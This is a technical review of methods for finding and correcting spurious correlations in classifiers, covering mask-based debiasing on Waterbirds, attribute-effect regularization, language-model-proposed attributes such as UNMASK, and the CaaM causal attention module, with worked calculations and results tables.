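Venkataramani and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74% to 93%, but the gain is only 7.5 points over the best ERM result they cite (85.5%). Hand-drawn boxes around the birds gave 93.0%, and reviewing suggested masks instead gave 92.6%. On a new test set with unfamiliar backgrounds such as mountains and dams, accuracy stayed at about 93%, while last-layer retraining with group labels (DFR) fell from 92% to 84%. The masks have to be fairly exact, though. On a version of Colored MNIST with coloured backgrounds, rough crops and boxes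 raised accuracy only from 59% to 63%, while pixel-level masks raised it to about 99%.

Venkataramani and colleagues call the mask generation unsupervised, but people still have to decide beforehand that the object is causal and its surroundings are not, and then review the masks. The suggested masks were right in 96% of cases, so a reviewer who checked a fifth of the 4,795 training images would correct about 40 of roughly 960 masks. The images can be sampled at random from each class, so nobody has to search for waterbirds on land.

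The suggestions use an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the network's prediction. Venkataramani and colleagues reason that a network misled by a spurious correlation relies mainly on the background, so the mask that matches the map least is often the object. However, their algorithm picks the mask with the lowest Dice loss. Dice loss is normally low when two regions overlap well, so the algorithm as written would suggest the region with the most attribution.

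### What high attribution means

The right reading depends on which part of the image the network attends to, and Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found in *Decompose-and-Compose* that this differs between datasets. They averaged the attribution scores over the pixels of each part of the image. On Waterbirds, the bird scored higher than the background. On Dominoes, which pairs a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1, the digit scored higher than the vehicle. The digit agrees with the class of vehicle 90% of the time. On both datasets, the tendency was strongest for images with a low loss. Noohdani and colleagues conclude that a network attends to whichever part makes the label easier to predict across the whole dataset.

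A rule that treats high-attribution features as causal would therefore be right on Waterbirds and wrong on Dominoes, and the opposite rule would fail on Waterbirds. High attribution on the bird also doesn't mean that the background is harmless, since the same Waterbirds network scored only 70.8% on the worst group.

We also can't tell from a method's score whether its rule was right. MaskTune, an earlier method, assumes that the high-attribution region is spurious, so it hides that region and trains the network further. In the comparison by Noohdani and colleagues, MaskTune raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.4%, although its assumption is wrong there on average. On Dominoes, where the assumption holds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 65.8%.

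*Decompose-and-Compose* sets a separate cutoff for each image with a low loss. It hides more and more pixels, starting with those of lowest attribution, and stops where the loss begins to climb steeply, which splits the image into a visible part and a hidden part. It then pastes the supposedly causal part of one image onto the remaining part of an image from another class and fills any gaps with the average colour of the batch. The new image keeps the label of the supposedly causal part, so a waterbird on water and a landbird on land can produce a waterbird on land. Finally, the method retrains the last layer on the original and combined images.

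If the supposedly causal part is really the background, the new image is labelled by its background, and retraining strengthens the shortcut. Noohdani and colleagues therefore tried both assumptions on every dataset and kept the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| Dataset | High-attribution part treated as causal | Low-attribution part treated as causal |
|---|---|---|
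| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs in varied surroundings) | 79% | 45% |
| CelebA | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| Dominoes | 19.6% | 89.2% |

The wrong choice lowers performance by 66 points on Waterbirds and 70 on Dominoes. The choice is a single yes-or-no decision for the whole dataset, but making it this way requires group labels on the validation images. Without those labels, one could look at a few dozen masks to see whether they contain birds or backgrounds.

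With the right choice, worst-group test accuracy was 92.3% on Waterbirds, the same as DFR, and 78.3% on MetaShift, compared with 72.8% for DFR. On CelebA it was 81.9%, below DFR's 88.3%. Noohdani and colleagues explain that some of the spurious features in CelebA belong to the hair itself. They count wavy hair in 46% of blond people and 29% of the others, and find that about 8% of people who are not blond are bald or wear a hat, compared with less than 1% of blond people. A mask cannot separate hair's colour from its waviness. Venkataramani and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for brightness and saturation, which affect the object as much as its surroundings.

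### Penalizing attributes in proportion to their effect

An attribute doesn't need its own region. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, start from a list of attributes that might be spurious, such as the rotation of a digit or the race of a tweet's author. Instead of sorting them into causal and spurious, they estimate how much changing each attribute would change the label, and train the classifier to respond by the same amount:

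$$L = L_{\text{task}} + R\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - f(x'_i)\big) - \widehat{TE}_i\Big]^2$$

Here f is the classifier's output, x′ᵢ is the same input with attribute i changed, and R sets the strength of the penalty. The hatted TEᵢ is the estimated causal effect of attribute i on the label. If the estimate for race is zero, the loss increases whenever rewriting a tweet to suggest an author of another race changes the predicted sentiment. The procedure requires the value of every attribute for every training example, as well as altered inputs. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite the tweets.

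They prove that the effects are identifiable in two situations. In one, the label depends only on the input, as when annotators see just the text, and one can generate inputs with the attribute set to a chosen value. The effect then follows from

$$P(Y \mid do(a)) = \sum_x P(Y \mid x)\,P(x \mid do(a))$$

In the other, the data include every attribute that affects the label. The proof doesn't cover unobserved attributes that affect both the label and the observed attributes, and the method has no guarantee when the label generates the input.

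Even when the effects are identifiable, the estimates get worse as the spurious correlation grows. The true effect is zero in the first three rows of this table, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero in the fourth. The columns show how often the spurious attribute agrees with the label, or with the variable that links it to the label.

| Dataset | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
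| Synthetic text, confounder observed | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Digits, rotation spurious | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, race spurious | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that inaccurate effect estimates can still be good enough if they rank the attributes correctly. Their theorem covers a linear classifier on fixed features, with causal and spurious attributes in separate coordinates. It uses a simpler penalty that multiplies the size of each attribute's weight by 1/|TE|, which penalizes weight on attributes with small estimated effects more heavily.

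Suppose the estimated effects are 0.4 for a causal attribute and 0.3 for a spurious one whose true effect is zero. The multipliers are then 2.5 and 3.3. If the classifier's weight vector must have length 1, the penalty is 2.5 with all the weight on the causal attribute, 3.3 with all of it on the spurious one, and 4.0 with weights of 0.8 on the causal attribute and 0.6 on the spurious one. A strong enough penalty therefore makes the classifier use only the causal attribute. If the estimates were swapped, it would use only the spurious one.

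With several attributes, the estimated effects of the causal attributes must exceed those of the spurious ones by a factor that depends on the classifiers' weights and the number of attributes of each kind. If they do, the theorem guarantees only that the best causal classifier scores better on the objective than the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, not that it scores better than every other classifier.

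This result doesn't carry over directly to the penalty in the first formula, which treats the estimate as a target. If the estimated effect of rotation is 0.31, the formula penalizes a classifier that ignores rotation. The ranking can also fail. In the hidden-confounder data, the estimate for the spurious attribute is 0.70, so the causal attribute needs an estimate above 0.70, on a scale that ends at 1, to rank higher.

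The method nevertheless did well in experiments. Kumar and colleagues measured the average of the majority and minority accuracies, and how much the predicted probability shifted when only the spurious attribute changed. On the synthetic text with a hidden confounder, their method had the best accuracy at every level of correlation. On the digits, its accuracy was similar to that of most alternatives, but its predictions depended much less on rotation. On the tweets, its predictions depended least on race, and its accuracy was close to ERM's. A competing method that had correctly identified race as spurious was more accurate on the tweets, but its predictions depended on race even more than ERM's did.

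### Letting a language model propose the attributes

The list of attributes still has to come from somewhere. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model write it for text data, and then test whether the trained classifier depends on each entry:

1. A language model reads small batches of unlabelled examples, from a sample of 5,000, and proposes surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
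2. Other steps repair faulty code and merge duplicates. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, provided that the association recurs in another part. This leaves up to ten patterns.
3. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it usually accompanies. A pattern survives if the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
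4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and a different language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than a set minimum, *UNMASK* counts the pattern as exploited.
5. The code for the exploited patterns divides the training data into groups for DFR or another debiasing method.

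Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. The ten patterns included word overlap for entailment and negation for contradiction, both known from earlier research. The classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine of the patterns, and the one built on RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of contradiction in the data were ten times higher when it was present. A strong correlation in the training set does not by itself show that a model uses it.

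One debiasing method that uses these patterns reweights the groups and combines the classifier with a deliberately biased one. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, from 52.4% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs. RoBERTa gained 4.1 points. Erasing the patterns from BERT's representation instead lowered its ordinary MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. Joshi and colleagues would expect this, since negation and word overlap are necessary features.

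The results on CivilComments make it possible to separate the value of the proposals from the value of the testing. Ravuru and Srivastava trained the same BERT classifier with DFR, changing only how they found the attributes:

| Source of the attributes | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| The same kind of words, with statistical validation | 68.2% |
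| Language model proposals without validation | 65.1% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8% |
| Hand-labelled groups (earlier published result) | 70.1% |

Before they were validated, the proposals were barely better than counting words, so most of their value appeared only after testing. The ranking also depends on the debiasing method. When Ravuru and Srivastava combined the classifier with a biased one instead of using DFR, the word list reached 69.3% and *UNMASK* 66.0%. The *UNMASK* groups made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments that mention an identity but less accurate on toxic ones.

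As a control, they ran the procedure on film reviews. It found ten words per dataset strongly associated with a positive or negative label, and of the 13 that it could test by editing, it counted none as exploited. The classifier may still use words such as "excellent", but an edit has to preserve the sentiment, so it replaces one positive word with other positive language, and the prediction barely changes. The test thus detects dependence on a pattern beyond what the label justifies, which is the kind of dependence that debiasing should remove.

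The test relies on the quality of the edits. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the label. When a text contains several patterns, an edit removes them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) differs from *UNMASK* in this respect. It switches off the coordinates of the classifier's last layer one at a time and favors those that matter most for the classifier's correct predictions. This method needs no attribute names, but it produces nothing a reviewer can read, and it measures how much the model relies on a coordinate rather than how relevant the coordinate is to the true label.

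### Naming attributes in images

For images, a captioning model can make it possible to search for spurious attributes in text. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) extracts keywords from the captions and uses a second model to score how strongly each keyword is associated with the classifier's mistakes.

In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the language model more context. They subtract the average representation of a class's misclassified images from that of its correctly classified ones, and retrieve the sentences that best match the difference. These sentences mention the ocean for waterbirds, bamboo forests for landbirds, and, for chest X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the chest tubes that doctors insert as treatment. GPT-4o reads the sentences without seeing the images and suggests attributes. The researchers then compare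 error rates on images with and without each attribute, and discard attributes that make no difference. For each remaining attribute, they retrain a separate last layer on balanced data. The same procedure can use scanner metadata, which contain information that no caption would include.

Without classes, a method can't start from a classifier's mistakes. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study models that retrieve images for a text query. They caption every image in a collection, extract the things mentioned, and compare how often each appears in the top results and in the whole collection. When they searched a collection of faces for "good", one model returned a higher share of smiling people than the collection contained. For the query "person", 14 of the 15 associations they could check on a second set of faces had the same direction there.

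Parent and colleagues argue that the captioning model may itself be biased. If it mentions an attribute in a fraction α of the images that have it and β of those that don't, the expected difference in the captions is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

so the direction is right whenever α is greater than β. For example, suppose that 20% of a collection and 40% of the top results show smiling people, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The captions then mention smiling in 22% of the collection and 34% of the top results, a difference of 12 points instead of 20.

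The argument requires α and β to be the same in the top results as in the collection. Suppose that 30% of the people smile in both, but the captions mention 90% of the smiles in the top results and only 50% in the collection. With β still 0.1, the rates in the captions are again 34% and 22%, although there is no real difference. This could easily happen if the captioning and retrieval models learned similar associations from similar data.

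Other recent work uses language to repair the models as well. *PRISM* (2025) is designed for models such as CLIP. These models represent images and text in a shared space, so a spurious correlation found in text can help correct the image representations. *SAGE* (2026) generates additional training images from varied prompts. Compared with the best earlier method without group labels, it reports worst-group gains of 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. These gains are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how accurately it identifies spurious attributes.

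### The annotating model's idea of relevance

Pretrained models supply knowledge that the training set lacks. Given a task description, a language model would probably label the colour of a handwritten digit as spurious, which is correct for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. The model has learned what such tasks usually require, so its annotation is reliable only to the extent that the task is typical.

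Some methods explicitly filter attributes by relevance. *Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) had GPT-4o propose 12,848 possible bias attributes from image captions, then kept the 3,857 that scored highly enough for social relevance. This filter suits a study of social bias, but it could discard the background attributes that explain why a classifier fails on waterbirds.

More often the selection is hard to see because it lies in what the model leaves out. If a captioning model never describes the lighting, α and β are both zero and lighting can't appear in the results, however strongly the classifier depends on it. *UNMASK* recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked in CivilComments but missed "male" and "female". It also can't find topics or writing styles that are undetectable with a short piece of code.

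A proposed attribute may also be part of the task. On the safety portion of RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals predicted the preference perfectly. But a safe answer may require refusing, and they had no trained model on which to test the pattern. Someone who knows the task should therefore review the proposed attributes before any method penalizes them. Parent and colleagues ran several captioning models and got similar results. Using several models helps correct for the quirks of one, but it doesn't reveal attributes that all of them omit. To find those, one can look at the images that the classifier still gets wrong after every named attribute has been balanced.

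## Training a causal attention module that labels its own confounders

CaaM, the causal attention module of Wang and colleagues, needs no masks, attribute names or recorded environments. During training, it repeatedly divides the images into splits and trains the network to use features whose relation to the label is the same in every split. The network has two complementary sets of attention weights, one meant to keep the causal features and the other meant to collect the spurious ones. The spurious features then determine the next division of the images.

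### Why coarse splits can remove the wing

CaaM addresses a problem with context labels. Comparing contexts requires every class to appear in every split, but some combinations, such as fish in the sky, barely exist, so researchers have to merge contexts until each split contains every class. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one merged split combines sky and grass, and the birds in the sky have their wings spread. This split differs from the others in its birds as well as its backgrounds, so a method that ignores whatever varies between splits may ignore the wings along with the sky. Wang and colleagues call this *over-adjustment*.

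The context labels in NICO, the paper's main dataset, make the problem more likely. Some describe places, such as "on grass", but others describe the animal, such as "flying" or "standing" for birds and "black", "brown" or "white" for bears.

In the formal version, the wing is a mediator M between the image X and the label Y. If the splits s reflect only the confounder, the back-door adjustment becomes

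$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_{s}\sum_{m} P(Y \mid X,s,m)\,P(m \mid X)\,P(s)$$

If the splits also carry information about the wing, P(m | X, s) replaces P(m | X), and the result is no longer the causal effect.

Suppose that X records only whether a photograph shows a bird, and half of the photographs do. A wing-like shape is visible in 80% of the bird photographs and 20% of the others. A careless annotator goes by the shape alone and writes "bird" for 90% of the images with it and 10% of those without. The background doesn't influence the label. Suppose also that 90% of the images with the shape go into the first split and 90% of those without go into the second.

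| | Photograph of a bird | Other photograph |
|---|---|---|
| P(wing given X) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| P(wing given X), first split | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| P(wing given X), second split | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Average over the two splits | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Probability of the label "bird", correct | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Probability of the label "bird", over-adjusted | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The true effect of X on the label is 0.48, but the adjustment gives 0.22. If the splits separated the wings perfectly, the adjustment would give zero, because the wing would not vary within a split.

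The example works because X is a yes-or-no summary. In CaaM, X is the whole image, and the pixels already determine whether a wing is visible. P(m | X) and P(m | X, s) are therefore both 0 or both 1, so the two formulas agree. Over-adjustment is still a plausible risk when a penalty removes whatever varies between coarse splits, but comparing the formulas does not prove that it happens in an image classifier.

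### Two attentions from one set of scores

The convolutional version of CaaM starts with the attention module of Woo and colleagues, which computes a score z for every channel and position of the feature maps x. CaaM uses the scores twice:

$$c = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\odot x, \qquad s = \mathrm{sigmoid}(-z)\odot x$$

Here ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, c is the supposedly causal part and s is the supposedly spurious part. A score of 2 gives c a weight of 0.881 and s a weight of 0.119, so a feature with the value 10 contributes 8.81 to c and 1.19 to s. A score of zero splits the feature equally between them.

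CaaM blocks replace the last M blocks of a ResNet-18. Between consecutive CaaM blocks, a merge step passes c and s through convolutions and adds the results, and the next block splits the sum into a new c and s. The classifier for new images uses only the c from the last block.

In the transformer version, the same idea gives

$$c = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)v, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)v$$

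The two weights for each patch do not add up to 1. For three patches with scores of 2, 0 and −1, the first softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the second gives 0.035, 0.259 and 0.705. The second softmax reverses the ranking, but the sums for the three patches are 0.879, 0.373 and 0.747. The middle patch gets little weight in either part, so c and s together no longer preserve all of the input.

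Both versions also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If ĉ and ŝ are the results of the two attentions, the transformer block computes

$$c' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat c + x)) + \hat c + x, \qquad s' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat s)) + \hat s$$

where LN normalizes the features and MLP is a small feed-forward network. The next block receives c′ + s′. Wang and colleagues leave x out of the spurious part to keep the two parts distinct, but they add it in full to the causal part. The first convolutional block does the same.

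As a result, the background remains in c. Suppose the bird and the background both have the value 1 in the skip connection and in the features that the attention multiplies. With attention weights of 0.881 for the bird and 0.119 for the background, c contains 1.881 for the bird and 1.119 for the background. The bird's value is 1.7 times the background's, although its attention weight is 7.4 times as large. Later layers and the classifier have to suppress the remaining background.

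### Training the features

CaaM trains three classifiers on these features:

- **f** predicts the label from c + s, with ordinary cross-entropy. This loss keeps everything that predicts the training labels, whether causal or spurious, in at least one of the two parts.
- **g** predicts the label from c alone, with an additional penalty if the relation between c and the label differs between splits.
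- **h** predicts the label from s alone, with ordinary cross-entropy. Its errors later help to form the new splits.

The main text of the paper gives g the gradient penalty of IRMv1. According to the appendix, the actual training replaces it with a penalty from an earlier method called Unshuffle. Each split t has its own linear classifier W_t on the shared features, and the penalty measures how far these classifiers are from their average W̄:

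$$\min\ \sum_{t} \mathrm{CE}(W_t, c, t) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\left(\frac{\lVert W_t-\overline W\rVert_2}{\lVert W_t\rVert_1}\right)^{2}$$

CE is the average cross-entropy in a split and m is the number of splits. For new images, W̄ serves as g.

Suppose the classifiers for two splits both give the wing a weight of 1, but one gives the ground a weight of 2 and the other gives it −2. Their average is (1, 0), each classifier is a distance of 2 from it, and the absolute weights of each sum to 3. The penalty is therefore (2/3)² = 0.44 before multiplication by λ. Removing the ground from c would lower the penalty to zero. Scaling down all the weights would not lower it, because the denominator would shrink too.

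Wang and colleagues set λ to 50,000 or 500,000 in this step. These values are less extreme than they look, because the denominator sums over every weight in the classifier, and a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 of them. If the weights and their deviations are spread evenly, the penalty is the squared relative deviation divided by 5,120, so a λ of 50,000 multiplies the squared relative deviation by about 10.

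The main text and appendix also differ on how h is trained. In the main text, h trains together with everything else, so the loss from h also shapes the attention. In the appendix, the network trains with f and g first, then h trains on a fixed s. The paper's algorithm follows the appendix.

### Updating the partition

The partition is a table θ with a row for every training image and a column for every split. Each row holds the probabilities that the image belongs to each split, and the image goes to the most probable one. The update keeps s and h fixed and changes θ to make the invariance loss of h as large as possible:

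$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{t} \Big[\mathrm{CE}(h,s,t)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\mathrm{CE}(w\cdot h,s,t)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

This step does use the IRMv1 penalty, with λ set to one million. Choosing each image's most probable split gives no useful gradient, so Wang and colleagues use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to the log-probabilities and assigns each image to one split. It then computes gradients as if the assignment were a smooth softmax.

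The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model with cross-entropy. Use its features and classifier in place of s and h to find the first partition.
2. Initialize the network with its two attentions and the classifiers.
3. Train the network, f and the split classifiers on the current partition.
4. Freeze the features and train h on s.
5. Freeze h and update the partition.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for N rounds, and keep c and the average classifier W̄.

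| Setting | ResNet-18 | Transformer (T2T-ViT-7) |
|---|---|---|
| CaaM blocks or layers (M) | 2 | 4 |
| Splits (m) | 4 | 4 |
| Rounds (N) | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | SGD, 0.05 | AdamW, 0.001 |
| Epochs on NICO | 200 | 200 |
| Epochs on ImageNet-9 | 120 | 120 |
| Steps 4 and 5 | SGD, 0.1, up to 100 epochs each | The same |

The learning rate falls by a factor of five at epochs 80, 120 and 160 on NICO, and at 50, 80 and 100 on ImageNet-9. Steps 4 and 5 stop early if accuracy does not improve for five epochs. CaaM adds hardly any parameters, but two blocks raise the computation for one image from 3.64 to 4.46 billion operations, and the repeated partition updates lengthen training.

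Anyone rebuilding the method should watch the sizes of the splits, because the formula averages the loss within each split and so can favor very small ones. Suppose h classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and each of these has a gradient of −0.1 with respect to w. Nine of the wrong ones have a gradient of 2 and the tenth has a gradient of 3. With two splits, separating all ten wrong images from the rest gives a penalty of 2.1² + 0.1² = 4.4, while isolating only the worst image gives 3² + 0.09² = 9.0. EIIL instead divides by the size of the whole dataset, so it would group all ten. Training may stop long before it reaches this extreme, but a later group found CaaM's partitions badly unbalanced.

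### What decides which attention is causal

CaaM computes two complementary attentions, which it calls "causal" and "confounding", and training has to make the causal one focus on the bird. In the convolutional version with one CaaM block, the loss of f cannot do this, because the two attention weights sum to one and c + s is therefore the same whatever the scores are. If the loss of h also trains the attention, as in the main text, it rewards moving any predictive feature into s, whether that feature is the wing or the ground. Only the invariance loss treats causal and confounding features differently, and what it penalizes depends on the partition.

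The first partition comes from an ordinarily trained model. The rest of the method depends on the assumption, stated in the appendix, that this model has overfitted to the confounder to some extent. If the model relies on the ground, the splits will tend to separate birds on the ground from birds elsewhere, so the ground will look unstable and the penalty will push it out of c. Nothing else in the architecture or the losses indicates which feature is causal.

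CaaM therefore shares EIIL's weakness on a dataset like MCOLOR, where colour is both the easy feature and the causal one. The "causal" attention would probably capture shape instead. Colour would end up in s, which determines the next partition, so further rounds would tend to reinforce the mistake. Wang and colleagues report no test on data in which the easy feature is causal.

They argue that causal features cannot influence the partition update because these features are invariant across all distributions. That holds for real environments, but the update assigns each image to a split individually, so Lin and colleagues' result on free weights for each example also applies.

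The appendix also offers a proof that training converges. Better features give a better partition, which in turn gives better features, and the process can stop when both are correct. This shows at most that training can end at the correct solution. It could also end at a solution with the roles of bird and ground reversed. The feature and partition steps also use different penalties on different features, so the training is not a single minimax game, although Wang and colleagues describe it as one.

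In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) train a network normally, then replace its final averaging over positions with an attention module. They train the module and the classifier on a small balanced set, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. One test used a version of Dominoes where the object rather than the digit determines the label. They swapped the object or the digit for one from another image and measured how much the prediction changed. With their method, swapping the object accounted for 95.2% of the total change on average, compared with 81.6% for DFR and 69.9% for ordinary training. The balanced set provides outside information about which feature to ignore, but someone has to know the spurious feature to build that set.

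### Whether context causes the label

Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from context to label because models use context as a cue. Taken literally, this reason makes Y the model's prediction. But the model receives only the image, X, so context can affect the prediction only through X. There is then no back-door path to block, and P(Y | do(X)) is whatever the model predicts for that image. Adjusting for context would not change a prediction of "bird" for a bear on the ground.

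If Y is the label in the dataset, the arrow needs a different justification. The survey *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) also describes context as affecting both images and labels. However, an annotator who looks at the image and names the animal gives the context no separate route to the label either. It makes more sense to place the confounding between parts of the image:

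$$\text{background} \leftarrow \text{habitat} \rightarrow \text{animal} \rightarrow \text{label}$$

The background then correlates with the label without affecting it, like the dry leaves in the earlier example.

This graph supports CaaM's aim, but the training procedure doesn't compute the back-door adjustment. The paper gives every split the weight 1/m, regardless of how common it is, and sums over all N partitions without dividing by N, so the weights add up to N instead of 1. Neither slip affects training, because training never evaluates the sum. According to the appendix, adding up the losses of the splits would amount to ordinary training, and the method needs the invariance penalty to work. CaaM is thus better understood as invariant training on a learned partition, and the limits of such training apply to it.

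Other papers are more cautious about unobserved confounders. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) says that back-door adjustment is difficult to apply directly when the confounder is unobserved. *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (2021) draws a similar graph, with background, brightness and viewpoint as examples of confounders, but its method does not need to identify them.

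### Results on NICO and ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested CaaM on ten animal classes from NICO. Each class had seven contexts in training, some of them very rare, and three more that appeared only in testing. They also trained models on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, and tested them on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that ordinary classifiers misclassify. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks based on ResNet-18.

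| Method | Splits | NICO | ImageNet-9, averaged over texture clusters | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 42.61 | 94.40 | 33.67 |
| With ordinary attention | None | 42.46 | 94.09 | 34.31 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | None | 41.46 | 94.79 | 37.71 |
| ReBias (discourages reliance on texture) | None | 45.23 | 94.89 | 34.26 |
| IRM | Given | 41.46 | 94.41 | 33.52 |
| Unshuffle | Given | 43.00 | 94.33 | 34.41 |
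| CaaM | Given | 45.77 | 94.96 | 35.60 |
| CaaM | Learned | 46.62 | 95.83 | 38.55 |

CaaM with learned splits scores best in every column. On NICO it gains 4.2 points over ordinary attention, but only 1.4 over ReBias, which uses no splits. On ImageNet-A, Mixup beats CaaM with given splits by 2.1 points and trails CaaM with learned splits by only 0.8.

The gains are smaller with the transformer. NICO accuracy rises from 35.62% to 37.54% with given splits and 37.61% with learned ones. ImageNet-A accuracy rises from 31.28% to 32.01% with given splits and 32.38% with learned ones.

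The paper reports no repeated runs, standard deviations or confidence intervals. The size of the NICO test set is also unclear. The appendix mentions 50 images for each familiar context and 100 for each new one, which would make 6,500 if the numbers are per class. But nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/1,300, which suggests a test set of 1,300 images. An accuracy of 46% would then have a standard error of 1.4 points from sampling alone, or 0.6 points with 6,500 images. The 0.85-point advantage of learned over given splits on NICO could easily be due to chance. The gain over ordinary attention is more convincing, though different random seeds could change it as well.

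The "given" splits are also a weak form of human annotation. On NICO, Wang and colleagues sorted the images by context and cut the list into equal parts, so a split could combine unrelated contexts. On ImageNet-9, which has no context labels, they clustered texture features from a pretrained network. The experiments therefore do not show that CaaM's partition is better than one a person would design to keep the wings with the other causal features.

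### Which parts of the method matter

Unshuffle and CaaM with given splits use the same penalty on the same splits, but CaaM scores 2.8 points higher on NICO. This difference must come mostly from CaaM's complementary attention and extra losses rather than from the choice of environments.

Wang and colleagues ran two ablations on the learned partition. One replaced the partition update with random splits, and the other reinitialized the network's weights in every round.

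| Version | NICO, ResNet-18 | NICO, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Without CaaM (with ordinary attention) | 42.46% | 35.62% |
| CaaM with random splits | 43.38% | 36.15% |
| CaaM with weights reinitialized every round | 44.46% | 35.46% |
| Full CaaM | 46.62% | 37.61% |

When random splits replace the learned partition, the gain over ordinary attention shrinks from 4.2 to 0.9 points for ResNet-18 and from 2.0 to 0.5 for the transformer. This is the paper's best evidence that the learned partition contains useful information. It is consistent with the initial model having relied on the background in NICO, but it does not show that the method would find the causal feature in data where the initial model did not rely on the background.

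The numbers of blocks and splits matter less. With the given splits, ResNet-18 reached 44.54% with one CaaM block, 45.77% with two and 45.31% with four. It reached 44.92% with two splits, 45.77% with four and 45.74% with eight. In a separate experiment, the earlier intervention methods' accuracy was fairly stable with two to four splits but fell sharply when every context had its own split, as one would expect if many classes are missing from many contexts.

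Wang and colleagues also report that CaaM improves on ordinary attention by 9.64% in frequent contexts and 13.37% in rare ones. These cannot be percentage points, since the overall gain is 4.2 points. They are probably relative gains averaged over classes, so classes with low initial accuracy would strongly influence the average. Still, the larger gain in rare contexts fits what we would expect from a method that reduces reliance on the usual background.

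### Where the network looks

To check whether the attention is on the object, Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet-9 heatmaps with boxes drawn around the objects. The score is the share of the strongly highlighted area that lies inside the box. ResNet-18 scored 69.73% with ordinary attention, 73.61% with Unshuffle, 77.52% with CaaM using given splits and 78.37% with CaaM using learned splits. The transformer improved less, from 55.36% to 58.83%.

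For the ResNet, these heatmaps are class activation maps, not CaaM's attention weights. They show the positions that contribute to the predicted class, so they are more relevant to the final decision, but they don't test whether the two attentions separate bird from background. The score also counts only values above 0.9, so weaker reliance on the background does not lower it. A box usually includes some background too.

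CaaM's attention failed on some images with several objects, such as two bears, or horses with people. A rider is difficult for any partition by background, because the rider is a separate object that often appears with horses. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting for surrounding objects in future work.

### Later comparisons

A different group, at Shandong University, ran its own test of CaaM on NICO++, a larger successor to NICO. The group used CaaM as a baseline for its own method, BMCL (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Meta-Causal Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*).

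| Method | Small subset | Challenge track 1 | Challenge track 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.93% | 58.07% | 47.11% |
| Ordinary attention | 45.47% | 65.35% | 58.71% |
| Mixup | 49.06% | 66.47% | 56.25% |
| CaaM | 46.44% | 72.93% | 66.44% |
| BMCL | 52.02% | 84.66% | 78.81% |

The small subset has 2,870 training images in ten classes, and its test images show contexts absent from training. CaaM classified nine more of the 1,755 test images correctly than ResNet-18 did, but was slightly behind on the validation set. With 88,866 training images in track 1 and 57,425 in track 2, it gained more than 7 points over ordinary attention. The Shandong group attribute the poor result on the small subset to unbalanced partitions, which leave some of the split classifiers with few images. They also show heatmaps in which CaaM highlights a cyclist in a picture of a bicycle and a bench in a picture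 of a cat.

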